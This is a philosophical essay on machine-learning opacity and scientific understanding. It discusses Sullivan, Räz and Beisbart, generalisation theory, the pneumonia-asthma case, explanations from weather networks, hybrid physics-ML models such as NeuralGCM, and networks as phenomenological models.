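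In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan argues that whether someone understands something can depend on what is at stake. This is an odd idea, since two forecasters who know the same things about a storm would seem to understand it equally well, even if one is planning a picnic and the other is evacuating a town. Sullivan defends it with the example of Zoe and Thijs, who both use a website that recommends apartments because "users like you" chose similar ones. Zoe needs a home urgently and has reason to fear discrimination, while Thijs has six months and no such worry. According to Sullivan, Zoe must know more about how the website groups its users before she counts as understanding her recommendations. But Zoe also wants to know whether her nationality affected the list, which Thijs isn't asking. That question alone could explain why she needs more detail, so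 the example does not show that understanding depends on the stakes.

The internal problem matters more for Sullivan's original argument than the stakes do, because it remains even when the stakes are low. Sullivan herself says that low-risk models also need checking, though to a less demanding standard. A botanist who uses a network to tell two harmless species of moss apart, and hopes to learn how they differ, still has to find out whether the network responds to the leaves or to the colour of the collector's table.

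## The objection that we must know why the network succeeds

A botanist who suspects that her network responds to the colour of the table can photograph the moss on a different table. But she can only test for mistakes she has thought of. In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Räz and Beisbart (2022) argue that all users of networks have a similar problem, because nobody knows why networks succeed on new cases. They argue that this limits what people can understand about the world by using networks.

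Räz and Beisbart divide Sullivan's view into two claims. The Positive Thesis is that people can understand a phenomenon with a network only if the network has a suitable link to the phenomenon. The Negative Thesis is that people do not need to understand how networks work any better than they do now. Räz and Beisbart dispute only the Negative Thesis. They think Sullivan's comparison of three networks supports at most the Positive Thesis, since showing that a link is necessary does not show that a better understanding of the network is unnecessary.

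They also take the Negative Thesis to be about substantial but less than perfect understanding. A thesis about perfect understanding would be too easy to defend, since understanding a phenomenon perfectly with a network might well require understanding the network perfectly.

### Why a digit classifier is unlike a factorial program

Sullivan's factorial program is a harmless black box because its user knows which function it computes. To show that a network's user knows nothing comparable, Räz and Beisbart use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels. If every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

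2^(28 × 28) = 2^784 ≈ 10^236.

A perfect classifier would compute a function f that gives the right digit for every image of a digit. People have written down the values of f for the 70,000 images in the collection. Most of the 10^236 possible images are meaningless speckle, but those that show a digit are still far too numerous to label by hand. There are infinitely many factorials, but the rule "multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to n" defines every one of them, and nobody has a similar rule for what makes an image a 7.

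The trained network computes another function, f̂, which agrees with f on most of the test images. f̂ is so complex that researchers sometimes cannot anticipate how a small change to an image will change the output. Someone who knows what factorials are can predict what a correct factorial program will do with any number. But a network's user has no rule for f, and knows only that f̂ is usually close to it.

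One might object that anyone who can read knows f in a practical sense, since they can name a digit when they see it. Sullivan could add that people need to know only a model's general goal, as she says in her reply to Shech and Tamir. She treats the learned weights there as a matter of implementation. But a goal is much less specific than a function. A network that relies on rulers and a network that relies on the borders of moles can have the same goal, yet they will give different answers once somebody takes the ruler away. Unlike with digits, the user often cannot check the answer by looking at the mole, which is why doctors take biopsies.

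### Three things "understanding with a network" could mean

How much a user needs to know about a network depends on what she wants from it. Räz and Beisbart identify three achievements in Sullivan's paper that might count as using a network to understand a phenomenon, and argue that none of them amounts to explanatory understanding.

A model must reproduce a phenomenon to explain it, but predictive accuracy is not sufficient for explanation, since a barometer predicts storms without explaining them.

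A how-possibly explanation goes further but may still fail to explain what happened. For example, some computer simulations reproduce facts about the history of the Anasazi, an ancient people of the American Southwest. If the simulated people interact in ways the real ones did not, the simulation does not explain that history. Räz and Beisbart accept that a how-possibly explanation may give some understanding. Their argument assumes only that a how-actually explanation gives more. They also doubt that Deep Patient offers even a how-possibly explanation of disease, since it shows only that a prediction is possible.

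Heuristic value is the least demanding of the three. A network can suggest a good hypothesis even if its predictions are poor. Räz and Beisbart agree that networks are useful in this way and think philosophers should give this use more attention. But if understanding with a network means only this, the Negative Thesis is a very weak claim.

They also agree that networks can provide some objectual understanding, for instance by establishing correlations. Sorting organisms into species can improve people's grasp of a subject without explaining anything, and a network's classifications might do the same. So they disagree with Sullivan about explanatory understanding, which requires something close to a how-actually explanation.

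Räz and Beisbart are attacking a claim that Sullivan does make. She says that most networks provide only how-possibly explanations, but she also writes that Deep Patient could explain how diseases develop once researchers had resolved its link uncertainty.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To get a how-actually explanation from a network, a person needs reason to think that it predicts well because it uses features that explain the phenomenon.
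2. Someone who does not know why the network predicts well has no such reason.
3. At present, people do not know why networks predict well on new cases.
4. So at present, people cannot get how-actually explanations from networks.

In places, Räz and Beisbart go further and infer from people's ignorance that some networks do succeed for the wrong reasons. That does not follow, because every network could be succeeding for the right reasons without anyone knowing it. But the argument only needs the weaker claim that people cannot tell which networks succeed for the right reasons.

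The main evidence for the third step is an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained networks on two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. They then replaced the label of every training image with a random one, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled a truck, and trained the same networks again. The table shows the results without regularisation (techniques, such as dropout, meant to stop a network from memorising its examples).

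| Images | Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Because random labels gave the networks nothing to learn, they did no better on new images than guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. It was surprising that they could fit the random labels at all, and that this took only a little longer than fitting the true ones. Networks could even fit labels attached to pure noise. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For the CIFAR10 images, which they had cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is about 102,000 weights, while the network in the table had about 1.65 million.

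These results undermine the classical explanation of why a model generalises. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, compares a model's training error (its share of wrong answers on the training examples) with its true error (the probability that it gets a new case wrong). If training can choose only from a sufficiently limited class of functions, then, given enough examples, it is very likely that

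|true error − training error| ≤ ε

for every function in the class, where ε is some small number. The toy storm unit, for instance, can only draw a straight line between stormy and quiet days. If one line correctly separates a thousand days, this is unlikely to be luck, because no line could do so for most ways of labelling those days. But the CIFAR10 network could fit random labels, and then its training error was 0 while its true error was about 0.9. With the true labels, the difference was only about 0.14. The design and the training procedure were the same in both cases, so they cannot by themselves account for its success with the true labels.

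This also weakens Sullivan's case that modellers already know enough. Sullivan says machine learning rests on the assumption that a model that fits enough training examples will also fit new ones. The network trained on random labels fitted 50,000 examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Testing on held-out data would reveal this failure, but such a test shows only whether a network generalises, not why. Regularisation does not explain why networks generalise either. With all its regularisation techniques, the ImageNet network classified 77.84% of new images correctly. Without them, its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points but was still about 600 times better than chance.

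### Where the theory stands now

Räz and Beisbart were writing about what people knew in 2022, so progress in the theory of generalisation could have made their argument obsolete, but it has not done so yet. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews attempts to explain how networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases.

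The classical guarantees do not help when the data contain noise. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, but no network can predict random mistakes in new labels, so its true error is at least 5%. The gap between the two errors therefore never falls below five percentage points, however many examples the network trains on. Yet very large networks often do well under such conditions. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new cases may fall, then rise as the network becomes just big enough to fit all the training data, and then fall again.

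A popular explanation is that many functions fit the data perfectly and training tends to find a simple one. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas this explanation relies on the simplicity of a single function. They know of no theorem that connects that with generalisation in a comparable way. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case where a less simple model generalised better. They classified the MNIST digits with a simpler kind of model than a deep network and measured its simplicity by the overall size of its weights, with larger weights counting as less simple. When they first processed the images differently, this measure rose from about 220 to 390, but the error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

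Batterman and Woodward, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, argue that networks succeed because photographs of the real world have special statistical regularities that networks are well suited to exploit. This fits the experiment with random labels, where only the labels changed. But then no single explanation covers all kinds of data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the debate is "far from settled".

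*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that a mathematical theory of training is emerging, which would predict important statistics of a network's training and performance much as physics predicts the behaviour of matter. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, think that some opacity may be impossible to remove because training depends sensitively on the initial weights and the data. Both could be right, since physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. For now, however, the third step of Räz and Beisbart's argument stands.

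### What went wrong in the pneumonia study

Räz and Beisbart cite the pneumonia study as an example of a network that succeeds for the wrong reasons. In that study, patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk because they had received intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the original account, supports a somewhat different conclusion.

In the mid-1990s study, the networks had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of data, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that gives each feature of a patient a single weight. The researchers noticed the asthma pattern in a less accurate, rule-based model and asked doctors about it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account on the American Association for the Advancement of Science website. The doctors thought the pattern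 in the data was probably real.

Nobody observed the networks learning this pattern. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rule-based model had learned it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) wrote only that they "probably" had. Räz and Beisbart present the case as a concrete example of a network's error, but the error is only a sensible inference.

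Transparent models also learned the mistaken rule that asthma lowers risk. One was the logistic regression that the researchers chose over the networks. Another was the model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the data two decades later, which adds up a separate, readable graph for each feature and for a few pairs of features. The mistake came from the data, and the networks' opacity only made it harder to find.

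The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients. They still decided against using them, because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. If pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have rated their risk too low, and they could have been sent home. Results from the later model supported this worry. It gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

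The case also casts doubt on the remedy that Räz and Beisbart propose. They suggest that a network proven to generalise well even in the worst case would probably not rely much on spurious correlations. But theorems about generalisation usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Caruana and colleagues used 9,847 patient records for training and 4,352 for testing. Patients with asthma in both groups had received hospital care, so the asthma pattern would have improved predictions in both. A network could have been proven highly accurate on such records and still have led doctors to send home asthma patients who would die without hospital care.

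### Whether a wrong feature is a bad link

Sullivan can reply that relying on the wrong feature is a case of link uncertainty. She says that people want evidence that a model is responding to what makes a difference rather than to a proxy, and she warns against blaming the black box when they lack that evidence. In her reply to Shech and Tamir, she also counts confounding, where a hidden factor such as intensive care distorts a pattern, as a likely source of link uncertainty. If she is right, the pneumonia case supports the Positive Thesis and does not count against the Negative Thesis.

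Räz and Beisbart answer that knowing which features a network uses, and how it combines them for any input, is knowledge of the network itself. They add that link uncertainty and understanding of the network cannot be cleanly separated, since reducing the uncertainty usually involves learning something about the network, and learning more about the network can often reduce the uncertainty. So if the Positive Thesis is true and people need a good link, they will often need to understand the network better, which the Negative Thesis denies.

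The pneumonia case mostly supports this answer. To see the danger, someone had to know a fact about the model, that it rated asthma patients as lower risk, and a fact about the world, that hospitals gave these patients intensive care. The doctors already knew the second fact but could not apply it until they learned the first.

But the same example shows that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated, at least in thought. It would be more accurate to say that establishing a link requires both. Räz and Beisbart need this distinction themselves, because if the two were inseparable, they could not claim that people lack understanding of the network rather than evidence about the link.

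Sullivan could still point out that the researchers discovered the problem without examining the network's inner workings, and she suggests comparing black-box models with transparent ones. Such a comparison revealed the asthma problem, but Caruana notes in his slides that the network may have learned other bad patterns that the rule-based model missed. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it probably used information that they left out, and researchers could not identify that information by reading the rules.

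### Whether a theory of generalisation would explain the world

Even if researchers found a complete theory of why networks generalise, it might not help anyone understand storms or tumours. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, helps show why by distinguishing the system in the world, the data people collect from it, the function a model computes, the model itself and the procedure that trains it. Understanding *of* a model means explaining the function, the model or the training procedure. Understanding *with* a model means using at least one of those three to explain the data or the system.

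A theory of generalisation would explain why the function gives correct answers for new cases, so by this classification it would provide understanding of the network. For example, a network might forecast the afternoon weather in a harbour using only the harbour master's barometer reading. A theorem might establish that the forecast will be correct on 95% of afternoons, and the proof might show exactly why training finds such a good rule, but neither would help explain the storms.

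A theory that appeals to the structure of the data might do a little better. If Batterman and Woodward are right, explaining why networks succeed on photographs involves describing regularities that photographs have because of how the world is, so the explanation would give us some knowledge about the world. But these regularities are common to photographs in general, so a doctor could not learn from them what distinguishes a melanoma from a harmless mole.

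Räz and Beisbart, however, do not need a general theory of why networks succeed. They allow that someone might understand why one network performs well without such a theory, and they say that a single case in which this improves understanding of the phenomenon is enough to refute the Negative Thesis. In the pneumonia study, learning that the network assigned a low risk to patients with asthma would have been enough. Doctors could have combined this with what they knew about intensive care to explain why so few of those patients died.

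## What a single prediction would need in order to explain

The pneumonia study concerned a group of patients, but a forecaster often wants to explain a single event, such as the arrival of a storm. Beisbart asks when someone who learns from a network that p is true also understands why. He thinks this is possible but rare, because people seldom know whether the network contains an explanation of p.

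Beisbart's answer concerns what he calls the simple setting. A scientist has trained an ordinary network that makes reliable predictions. She knows how to train it and how to translate its numbers into statements about the world, but she has put in little knowledge of what she is predicting and has not examined what the network does with its input. She runs it once and gets the prediction p. Beisbart leaves out networks whose design fits a particular problem or makes them easier to explain. He chose this setting because it promises useful results from little prior knowledge, and because it can account for the common feeling that networks do not explain anything. He doesn't claim that most scientists work in it.

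### Five conditions

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Beisbart models explanatory understanding on the same pattern and keeps his conditions general, so that people with different theories of explanation can accept them. A person understands why p is the case if

1. she has an explanation of p;
2. the explanation is correct;
3. she accepts it;
4. she can reason with it;
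5. she is justified in accepting it.

Beisbart treats an explanation as an argument that leads to a statement about the event. Many arguments explain nothing, so an explanation must also contain a law, a cause or a mechanism, or follow a pattern of reasoning that unifies different phenomena. It must not contain irrelevant information, such as the day of the week in "The storm came because warm, moist air lay beneath cold air, and because it was Tuesday." Accepting an explanation may not require fully believing it.

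The fifth condition is the easiest to dispute. Neither de Regt nor Hills lists it, and Hills denies that understanding why p requires knowing that q explains p. But Beisbart's argument hardly depends on it, because a scientist who has no explanation already fails the third and fourth conditions.

### The forecast as an argument

Beisbart applies these conditions to the weather networks in *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (Weyn, Durran and colleagues, 2021), which were trained on past weather. These networks forecast six variables: the temperature near the ground and about a kilometre and a half up, three measures of how pressure changes with height, and the total water vapour above each point. Beisbart says they forecast four, but that was true of an earlier version. The researchers divided the globe into 24,576 cells, each about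 150 kilometres wide. Each forecast covers two six-hour steps, and repeating the process extends it to several weeks.

Let f be the function that a trained network computes, and x its input. Beisbart's reconstruction of a forecast then goes roughly like this:

- (i) At the two starting times, the input variables had the values x.
- (d) The atmosphere behaves in such a way that f correctly gives the later values of the forecast variables.
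- (r) So at the two later times, the forecast variables have the values f(x).

If those values amount to a storm over the valley, the argument leads to p. The first premise only describes the weather at the start, so whether the argument explains the storm depends mostly on (d).

(d) isn't a known law of nature or an immediate consequence of one. It doesn't identify causes either, since it links later values to earlier ones without showing which earlier values made the difference. For example, the networks had no data on sea temperature, and Weyn and colleagues describe their forecast of air temperature over the ocean as essentially a stand-in for sea temperature. A network might correctly predict warm air there next week from the warm air there now, when the air will actually be warm because the water beneath it is warm. The argument would then be sound but omit the cause.

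(d) does not describe a mechanism either. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* points out that networks, unlike other statistical models, contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. The inputs and outputs of the weather networks have physical meanings, but nobody can simply look up which of the 2.7 million weights represent rising air.

The remaining question is whether a network's predictions unify different phenomena. A weather network handles many different starting conditions, but Beisbart sees no reason to think it could predict anything besides the weather. Every network's prediction fits the pattern of (i), (d) and (r), but this similarity is too superficial to unify anything. The harbour master's reasoning also fits the pattern: the barometer has fallen, storms follow such falls, so a storm is coming.

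Beisbart leaves open the possibility that networks contain explanations. It may be possible to break (d) down into more informative assumptions. On his definition, a network *contains an explanation* if a proper description of its workings, in terms of the target phenomenon, includes a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern. Suppose researchers found a group of units that tracked how much warmer the air near the ground was than the air above it. The network would contain part of an explanation if it used this quantity to predict storms, but not if switching off those units left the forecasts unchanged, because the network must use the explanatory information. A network trained on planetary orbits has met this standard, but its makers had built much of Newton's mechanics into it.

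The weather networks raise a further difficulty, which Beisbart doesn't discuss. The 32 networks in the ensemble have slightly different weights, so there are 32 versions of f and 32 versions of (d). Wherever their forecasts differ, at most one can be exactly right. Physics-based forecasters also run many randomly varied versions of their model, but they can name the equations that all the versions share, whereas nobody can yet name the assumptions about the weather that the 32 networks have in common.

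The network also outputs numbers rather than a description of the event that the forecaster wants to explain. At each step, it produces 6 × 2 × 24,576 = 294,912 of them. A storm is a pattern in such data, and many different lists of numbers could show the same pattern. Most of the numbers have nothing to do with the storm, so the argument contains much irrelevant information. The output here is even further from a description of the storm than Beisbart suggests, because the networks do not forecast rain and a thunderstorm is usually much smaller than one of their cells. The forecaster would have to infer the storm from warm, moist conditions. But Beisbart is right not to rest his case on this difference, because another network could output the label "thunderstorm" directly, and conventional simulations also produce grids of numbers.

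### What people know about a simulation

A conventional weather simulation performs too many calculations for anyone to follow. Beisbart argues that scientists still know it contains explanatory laws, because its programmers assumed that air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations or some approximation to them. If we write the forecast as an argument, these equations are among the premises. So scientists can know that a model contains an explanation even when the model is opaque in Humphreys's sense.

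The length of the program doesn't account for the difference either. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, counted 5,417 lines of code for GraphCast, a weather network, and 376,578 for FV3, a physics-based model of the atmosphere. GraphCast's code is about seventy times shorter, but it doesn't describe the network's weights, which contain what the network has learned about the weather.

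However, the contrast is less sharp than Beisbart makes it. Conventional models represent clouds, radiation and rainfall with parameterisations, which are simplified formulas for processes too small for the model's grid. As Kochkov and colleagues note, these formulas are partly empirical, and modellers tune them by hand to match past data. Thunderstorms are an awkward example for Beisbart because a global model may use the equations of motion to account for how moist air reached the valley, but rely on a tuned formula to account for how that air became a storm.

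Some philosophers think such methods make simulations very hard to understand. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that parameterisation, tuning and improvised fixes tend to break down the separation between a model's parts. *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism (2010)* concludes that analytic understanding of complex climate models is extremely difficult or impossible. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, are more optimistic. They describe cases where modellers traced an error to one parameterisation, though they agree that the parts interact too closely for this always to work.

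These doubts concern which part of a simulation produced a given result. They do not show that the laws are missing, so Beisbart's comparison still holds for the first condition. But a scientist may know that her simulation contains the right laws and still be unable to work out what they contributed to a particular simulated storm. She then fails the fourth condition, as the network's user does.

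### Accepting an explanation that nobody has stated

Beisbart allows that a network's user who doesn't fully meet the conditions can still accept (i) and (d), and can also believe that the network contains the correct explanation without knowing what it is. He compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't know yourself.

A good record of predictions can help justify accepting (d). Beisbart says the weather networks did only slightly worse than a leading physics-based model, but Weyn and colleagues found this for forecasts about four to six weeks ahead. For the first two weeks, the physics-based forecasts were better. At five to six weeks, the two systems tied at forecasting the temperature 1.5 kilometres up, but neither did well. Their forecasts of departures from normal had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the actual departures, where 1 would be perfect.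 Such a record supports (d) only as a rough approximation. Beisbart sets errors aside for the sake of argument, though, and newer networks have much better records.

The scientist needs more to justify believing that the network contains the correct explanation. She might reason that earlier temperatures and pressures are among the causes of later ones, that the network uses them, and that it would be surprising if it predicted so well with false explanatory information. This inference is reasonable, but the network might instead succeed by exploiting correlations, or contain a how-possibly explanation that happens to give the right answers. The scientist also had to know some meteorology to recognise the inputs as causes. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He suggests that success over an extremely broad range of cases might one day justify the inference without such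 prior knowledge, but thinks the range of present networks is too narrow.

The fourth condition is harder to weaken. Someone who merely trusts that Berta knows the address can't get to the party. Similarly, a scientist who merely believes the network contains an explanation somewhere can't use it to work out what would have happened on a drier morning. With experience, she might learn to anticipate the network's forecasts. Beisbart would count that as a degree of objectual understanding, because her expectations would not rest on an explanation. He also doubts that she could meet the condition by delegating the reasoning to the network.

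Sullivan might say that the scientist lacks evidence connecting the network to the weather. Beisbart replies that such evidence could be very strong and still not help. If thousands of tests showed that a network accurately tracks the correlations between today's weather and tomorrow's, link uncertainty could be low by Sullivan's definition. But the scientist still wouldn't know whether the network had learned a law, a mechanism or merely a set of reliable signs. She has to find something in the network that could explain the storm before she can ask whether it is the actual explanation. Beisbart thinks link uncertainty may cover whether an explanation is the actual one, but not whether the network contains an explanation at all.

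Sullivan could also demand evidence about causes, but reducing link uncertainty would then require learning something about the network itself, as with the pneumonia network.

### Is the setting too narrow?

A critic might object that failure in the simple setting is trivial. A trainee who runs a weather simulation and reads off the result may also be unable to explain the storm, but only because she knows too little about the simulation. The failure may therefore not be specific to networks.

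Beisbart replies that this comparison is unfair. The scientist in the simple setting knows how to train her network, so we should compare her with someone who knows how to build a simulation. Building a simulation usually requires knowledge of laws or causes, while training a network does not. This is why researchers could build Deep Patient to predict diseases they could explain only poorly. Even when the person running a simulation lacks explanatory knowledge, its programmers used such knowledge to write it.

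This reply answers the charge of triviality. People who learn to make a good simulation learn much of what they need to explain its results, which need not be true of people who learn to make a good network. But few people could build a modern weather simulation alone, since the knowledge behind it is spread over many specialists and several decades. A forecaster who uses one may be closer to the trainee than to Beisbart's ideal builder. The main difference is that she can ask the specialists which laws they assumed, whereas nobody can tell the network's user what the network has learned.

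Training a network may also require more knowledge than the simple setting suggests. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning is never free of theory, because it needs conceptual or theoretical resources to draw any inference from data. The weather networks support this. Weyn and colleagues chose the temperature a kilometre and a half up because it reflects large-scale weather and is less affected by the daily heating of the ground, and they added water vapour to help capture tropical storm systems. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* that most weather networks learn from records of past weather that physics-based models helped to produce.

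So these networks are not a pure example of the simple setting. Still, someone can know why a variable is worth including without knowing what the network does with it. The researchers' knowledge helped them choose the input in (i), but it did not tell them what (d) contains.

A more radical objection is that networks provide a new kind of explanation, to which the usual requirements do not apply. Beisbart quotes Epstein and Axtell, who simulated artificial societies and suggested in 1996 that people might one day take "Can you explain it?" to mean "Can you grow it?" He answers that if anything that reproduces an event counts as explaining it, explaining is hard to distinguish from describing. This seems right, since a film of a storm reproduces it in great detail but does not explain why it came.

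### Building physics into the model

Beisbart's argument does not apply in the same way to hybrid models, which combine a network with known physics. Kochkov and colleagues built one called NeuralGCM. Its state, x, includes the wind, temperature, surface pressure and water in the air. In simplified form, the model computes how the state changes over time as

dx/dt = F(x) + N(x).

Here F comes from the equations for large-scale motion and heat in the atmosphere, which the programmers wrote into the model. N is a network that estimates the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and other processes too small for the grid, one vertical column of air at a time. The model adds F and N, advances the simulated weather by a short time step and repeats. During training, the researchers compared forecasts up to five days ahead with the weather record. They wrote F so that the training procedure could calculate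 how a small change in any of the network's weights would affect a forecast hundreds of steps later.

Premise (d) now has two parts. One states that large-scale air movements follow the equations in F, and the other that smaller processes change the air as N estimates. Scientists don't need to examine any weights to know that the first part contains laws. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation (2026)* similarly argues that generic networks do not represent their targets, but that theoretical constraints on a network's design can make representation possible.

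Because F handles the horizontal movement of moisture, Kochkov and colleagues could separate it from local gains and losses. A forecaster using such a model might therefore learn that the moist air over the valley had blown in from the sea. But the network gave only the net effect of rain and evaporation, so the researchers could not separate those two. In the next part of the explanation, vapour condenses and releases heat that drives the air upwards. N handles most of this, so the equations in F leave out much of what makes the event a thunderstorm.

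N may also contain things that are not part of the weather. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator (2025)*, the network learned from the difference between the output of F and the weather record. Shipway and colleagues note that a network trained this way may represent small-scale processes, correct numerical errors in the physical part, or both. A particular adjustment might describe a cloud or compensate for the coarse grid.

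*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which NeuralGCM probably gave a result for the wrong reason. When the researchers raised the model's sea surface temperature by up to four degrees, global rainfall rose by about 4.1% per degree, fairly close to the 3.4% in physics-based models. But the air high above the tropics cooled much more than in those models. The researchers traced most of this cooling to air that rose too strongly and cooled as it expanded.

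They suspect that a correlation in the training data was the underlying cause. In recent decades, the lower stratosphere has cooled while the sea has warmed, mainly because of changes in carbon dioxide and ozone. NeuralGCM had no information about either gas, so it probably learned to associate a warmer sea with a cooler stratosphere. Someone who knew that the model contained the correct laws of motion might have wrongly trusted it to explain the cooling. The laws in a model explain a particular result only if they account for that result.

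How much a hybrid model can explain depends on where its designers put the neural network. In one arrangement that Shipway and colleagues describe, a network forecasts the large-scale weather, and a physics-based model is then adjusted towards that forecast as it runs. The physical equations may help explain local details, but the large-scale pattern comes partly from the network.

*Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model (2026)* describes a more limited replacement. The researchers replaced a climate model's simplified treatment of deep storm clouds with a network trained on a much more detailed simulation. The new model ran stably for over a decade and produced more realistic amounts and timing of rainfall. The network is harder to understand than the rough physical account of storms it replaced, but scientists who want to know why the storms form can study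 the detailed simulation, which represents individual storms.

Researchers can also use data to find an equation instead of training a network. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate (2026)* reports that this worked well in a version of the climate model ICON-A, once the researchers had readjusted the new equations together with the old ones. People can read such an equation, but they still need evidence that it describes a cause.

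Hybrids suit some explanatory questions better than others. *Subseasonal Predictability and Atmospheric Dynamics of the 2025 Los Angeles Wildfires (2026)* used NeuralGCM to study the weather behind the January 2025 fires, running it 1,000 times from the start of December 2024 to the end of January and varying the starting conditions only slightly. Large-scale winds and pressure patterns fall mainly within F, so the model is better suited to help explain them than to explain a thunderstorm. But its grid cells were roughly 300 kilometres wide, so explaining the gusts that drove the flames through particular canyons would require a much finer model.

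## The view that networks describe regularities but not causes

NeuralGCM's developers knew that it contained laws of motion because they had written them in. When a network learns everything from data, people may have excellent evidence that its outputs match the world without knowing why they match. Jensen thinks this is usually the case when scientists use networks. Sullivan (2022) attributed the lack of understanding to link uncertainty, a shortage of evidence connecting the model to its target. According to Jensen, networks are well grounded in evidence, and the obstacle is mechanism uncertainty, where people don't know what causes the dependencies a network has found. She therefore regards networks as phenomenological models, which describe regularities in observations but not their causes.

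### A formula for hydrogen

Physics has a famous example of such a model. Glowing hydrogen gives off light at only certain sharp wavelengths. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible ones, and in 1888 the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg generalised it. In modern notation, each wavelength λ satisfies

1/λ = R(1/m² − 1/n²),

where m and n are whole numbers, n is the larger, and R is a constant of about 1.097 × 10⁷ per metre. With m = 2 and n = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, which is hydrogen's red line. With m = 3 and n = 4, it gives about 1,875 nanometres, in the infrared, and Friedrich Paschen found a line there in 1908.

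At the time, nobody knew why the formula worked. The numbers m and n only labelled the lines, and physicists had chosen R to fit the measurements. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can occupy only certain orbits and emits light when it drops from orbit n to orbit m. He calculated R from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, and came within about 6% of the measured value. Physicists later gave up the orbits but kept the drops between energy levels. The evidence for the formula was already excellent before Bohr, but finding more lines in the right places would not have shown what produced them.

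*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) also compares machine-learning models with phenomenological ones. The comparison is a little generous to networks, though. Rydberg's formula fits on one line and visibly subtracts one term from another, which suggested to Bohr that the light carried off a difference in energy. A network's regularity is spread over millions of weights, so a physicist can't get such a clue just by looking at them.

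### The comparison with toy models

Sullivan compares networks to toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised, such as Schelling's checkerboard. In her view, both give how-possibly explanations until someone reduces the link uncertainty. Jensen concludes that the comparison generally overstates what networks contribute to explanation and leads people to expect too much of them.

Schelling's model proposed a cause, so someone who doubted it in 1971 could ask people which neighbours they wanted. Deep Patient did not propose one, which leaves a researcher who wonders why it gives a particular patient a high risk with no hypothesis to test.

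Jensen's conclusion is about networks in general, so it allows for exceptions, such as when a scientist already has a causal hypothesis and builds it into the network.

### Several causes, one pattern

Calling a model phenomenological does not settle whether it can explain anything. Most people would accept that a helium balloon grew because someone warmed it. They might cite the gas law, under which volume is proportional to absolute temperature at constant pressure. Raising the balloon's temperature by a tenth, from 280 to 308 kelvin, increases its volume by about a tenth. The law leaves out molecules, but it correctly predicts the effect of warming the gas. A regularity can therefore support a modest causal explanation without a known mechanism, provided it still holds when someone intervenes. The harbour master's rule that a falling barometer means a storm fails this test, because forcing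 the needle down would not bring a storm.

Observational data often can't show which sort of regularity a network has found. Suppose X is the level of a protein in patients' blood and Y is the severity of their disease. Both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A doctor then gives a drug that lowers X from 2 to 0 and has no other direct effect. The table shows three mechanisms that would produce exactly the same records before anyone took the drug. Each E is independent random variation with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

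| What produces the correlation | Expected severity before the drug | Expected severity after the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The protein worsens the disease: Y = 0.8X + 0.6E | 1.6 | 0 |
| The disease raises the protein: X = 0.8Y + 0.6E | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| An infection Z raises both: X = √0.8 Z + √0.2 E₁ and Y = √0.8 Z + √0.2 E₂ | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A network trained on enough of these records would forecast a severity of 0.8X. Until someone gave the drug, this would be the best possible forecast under all three mechanisms, so its accuracy on new patients would not show whether the drug would help.

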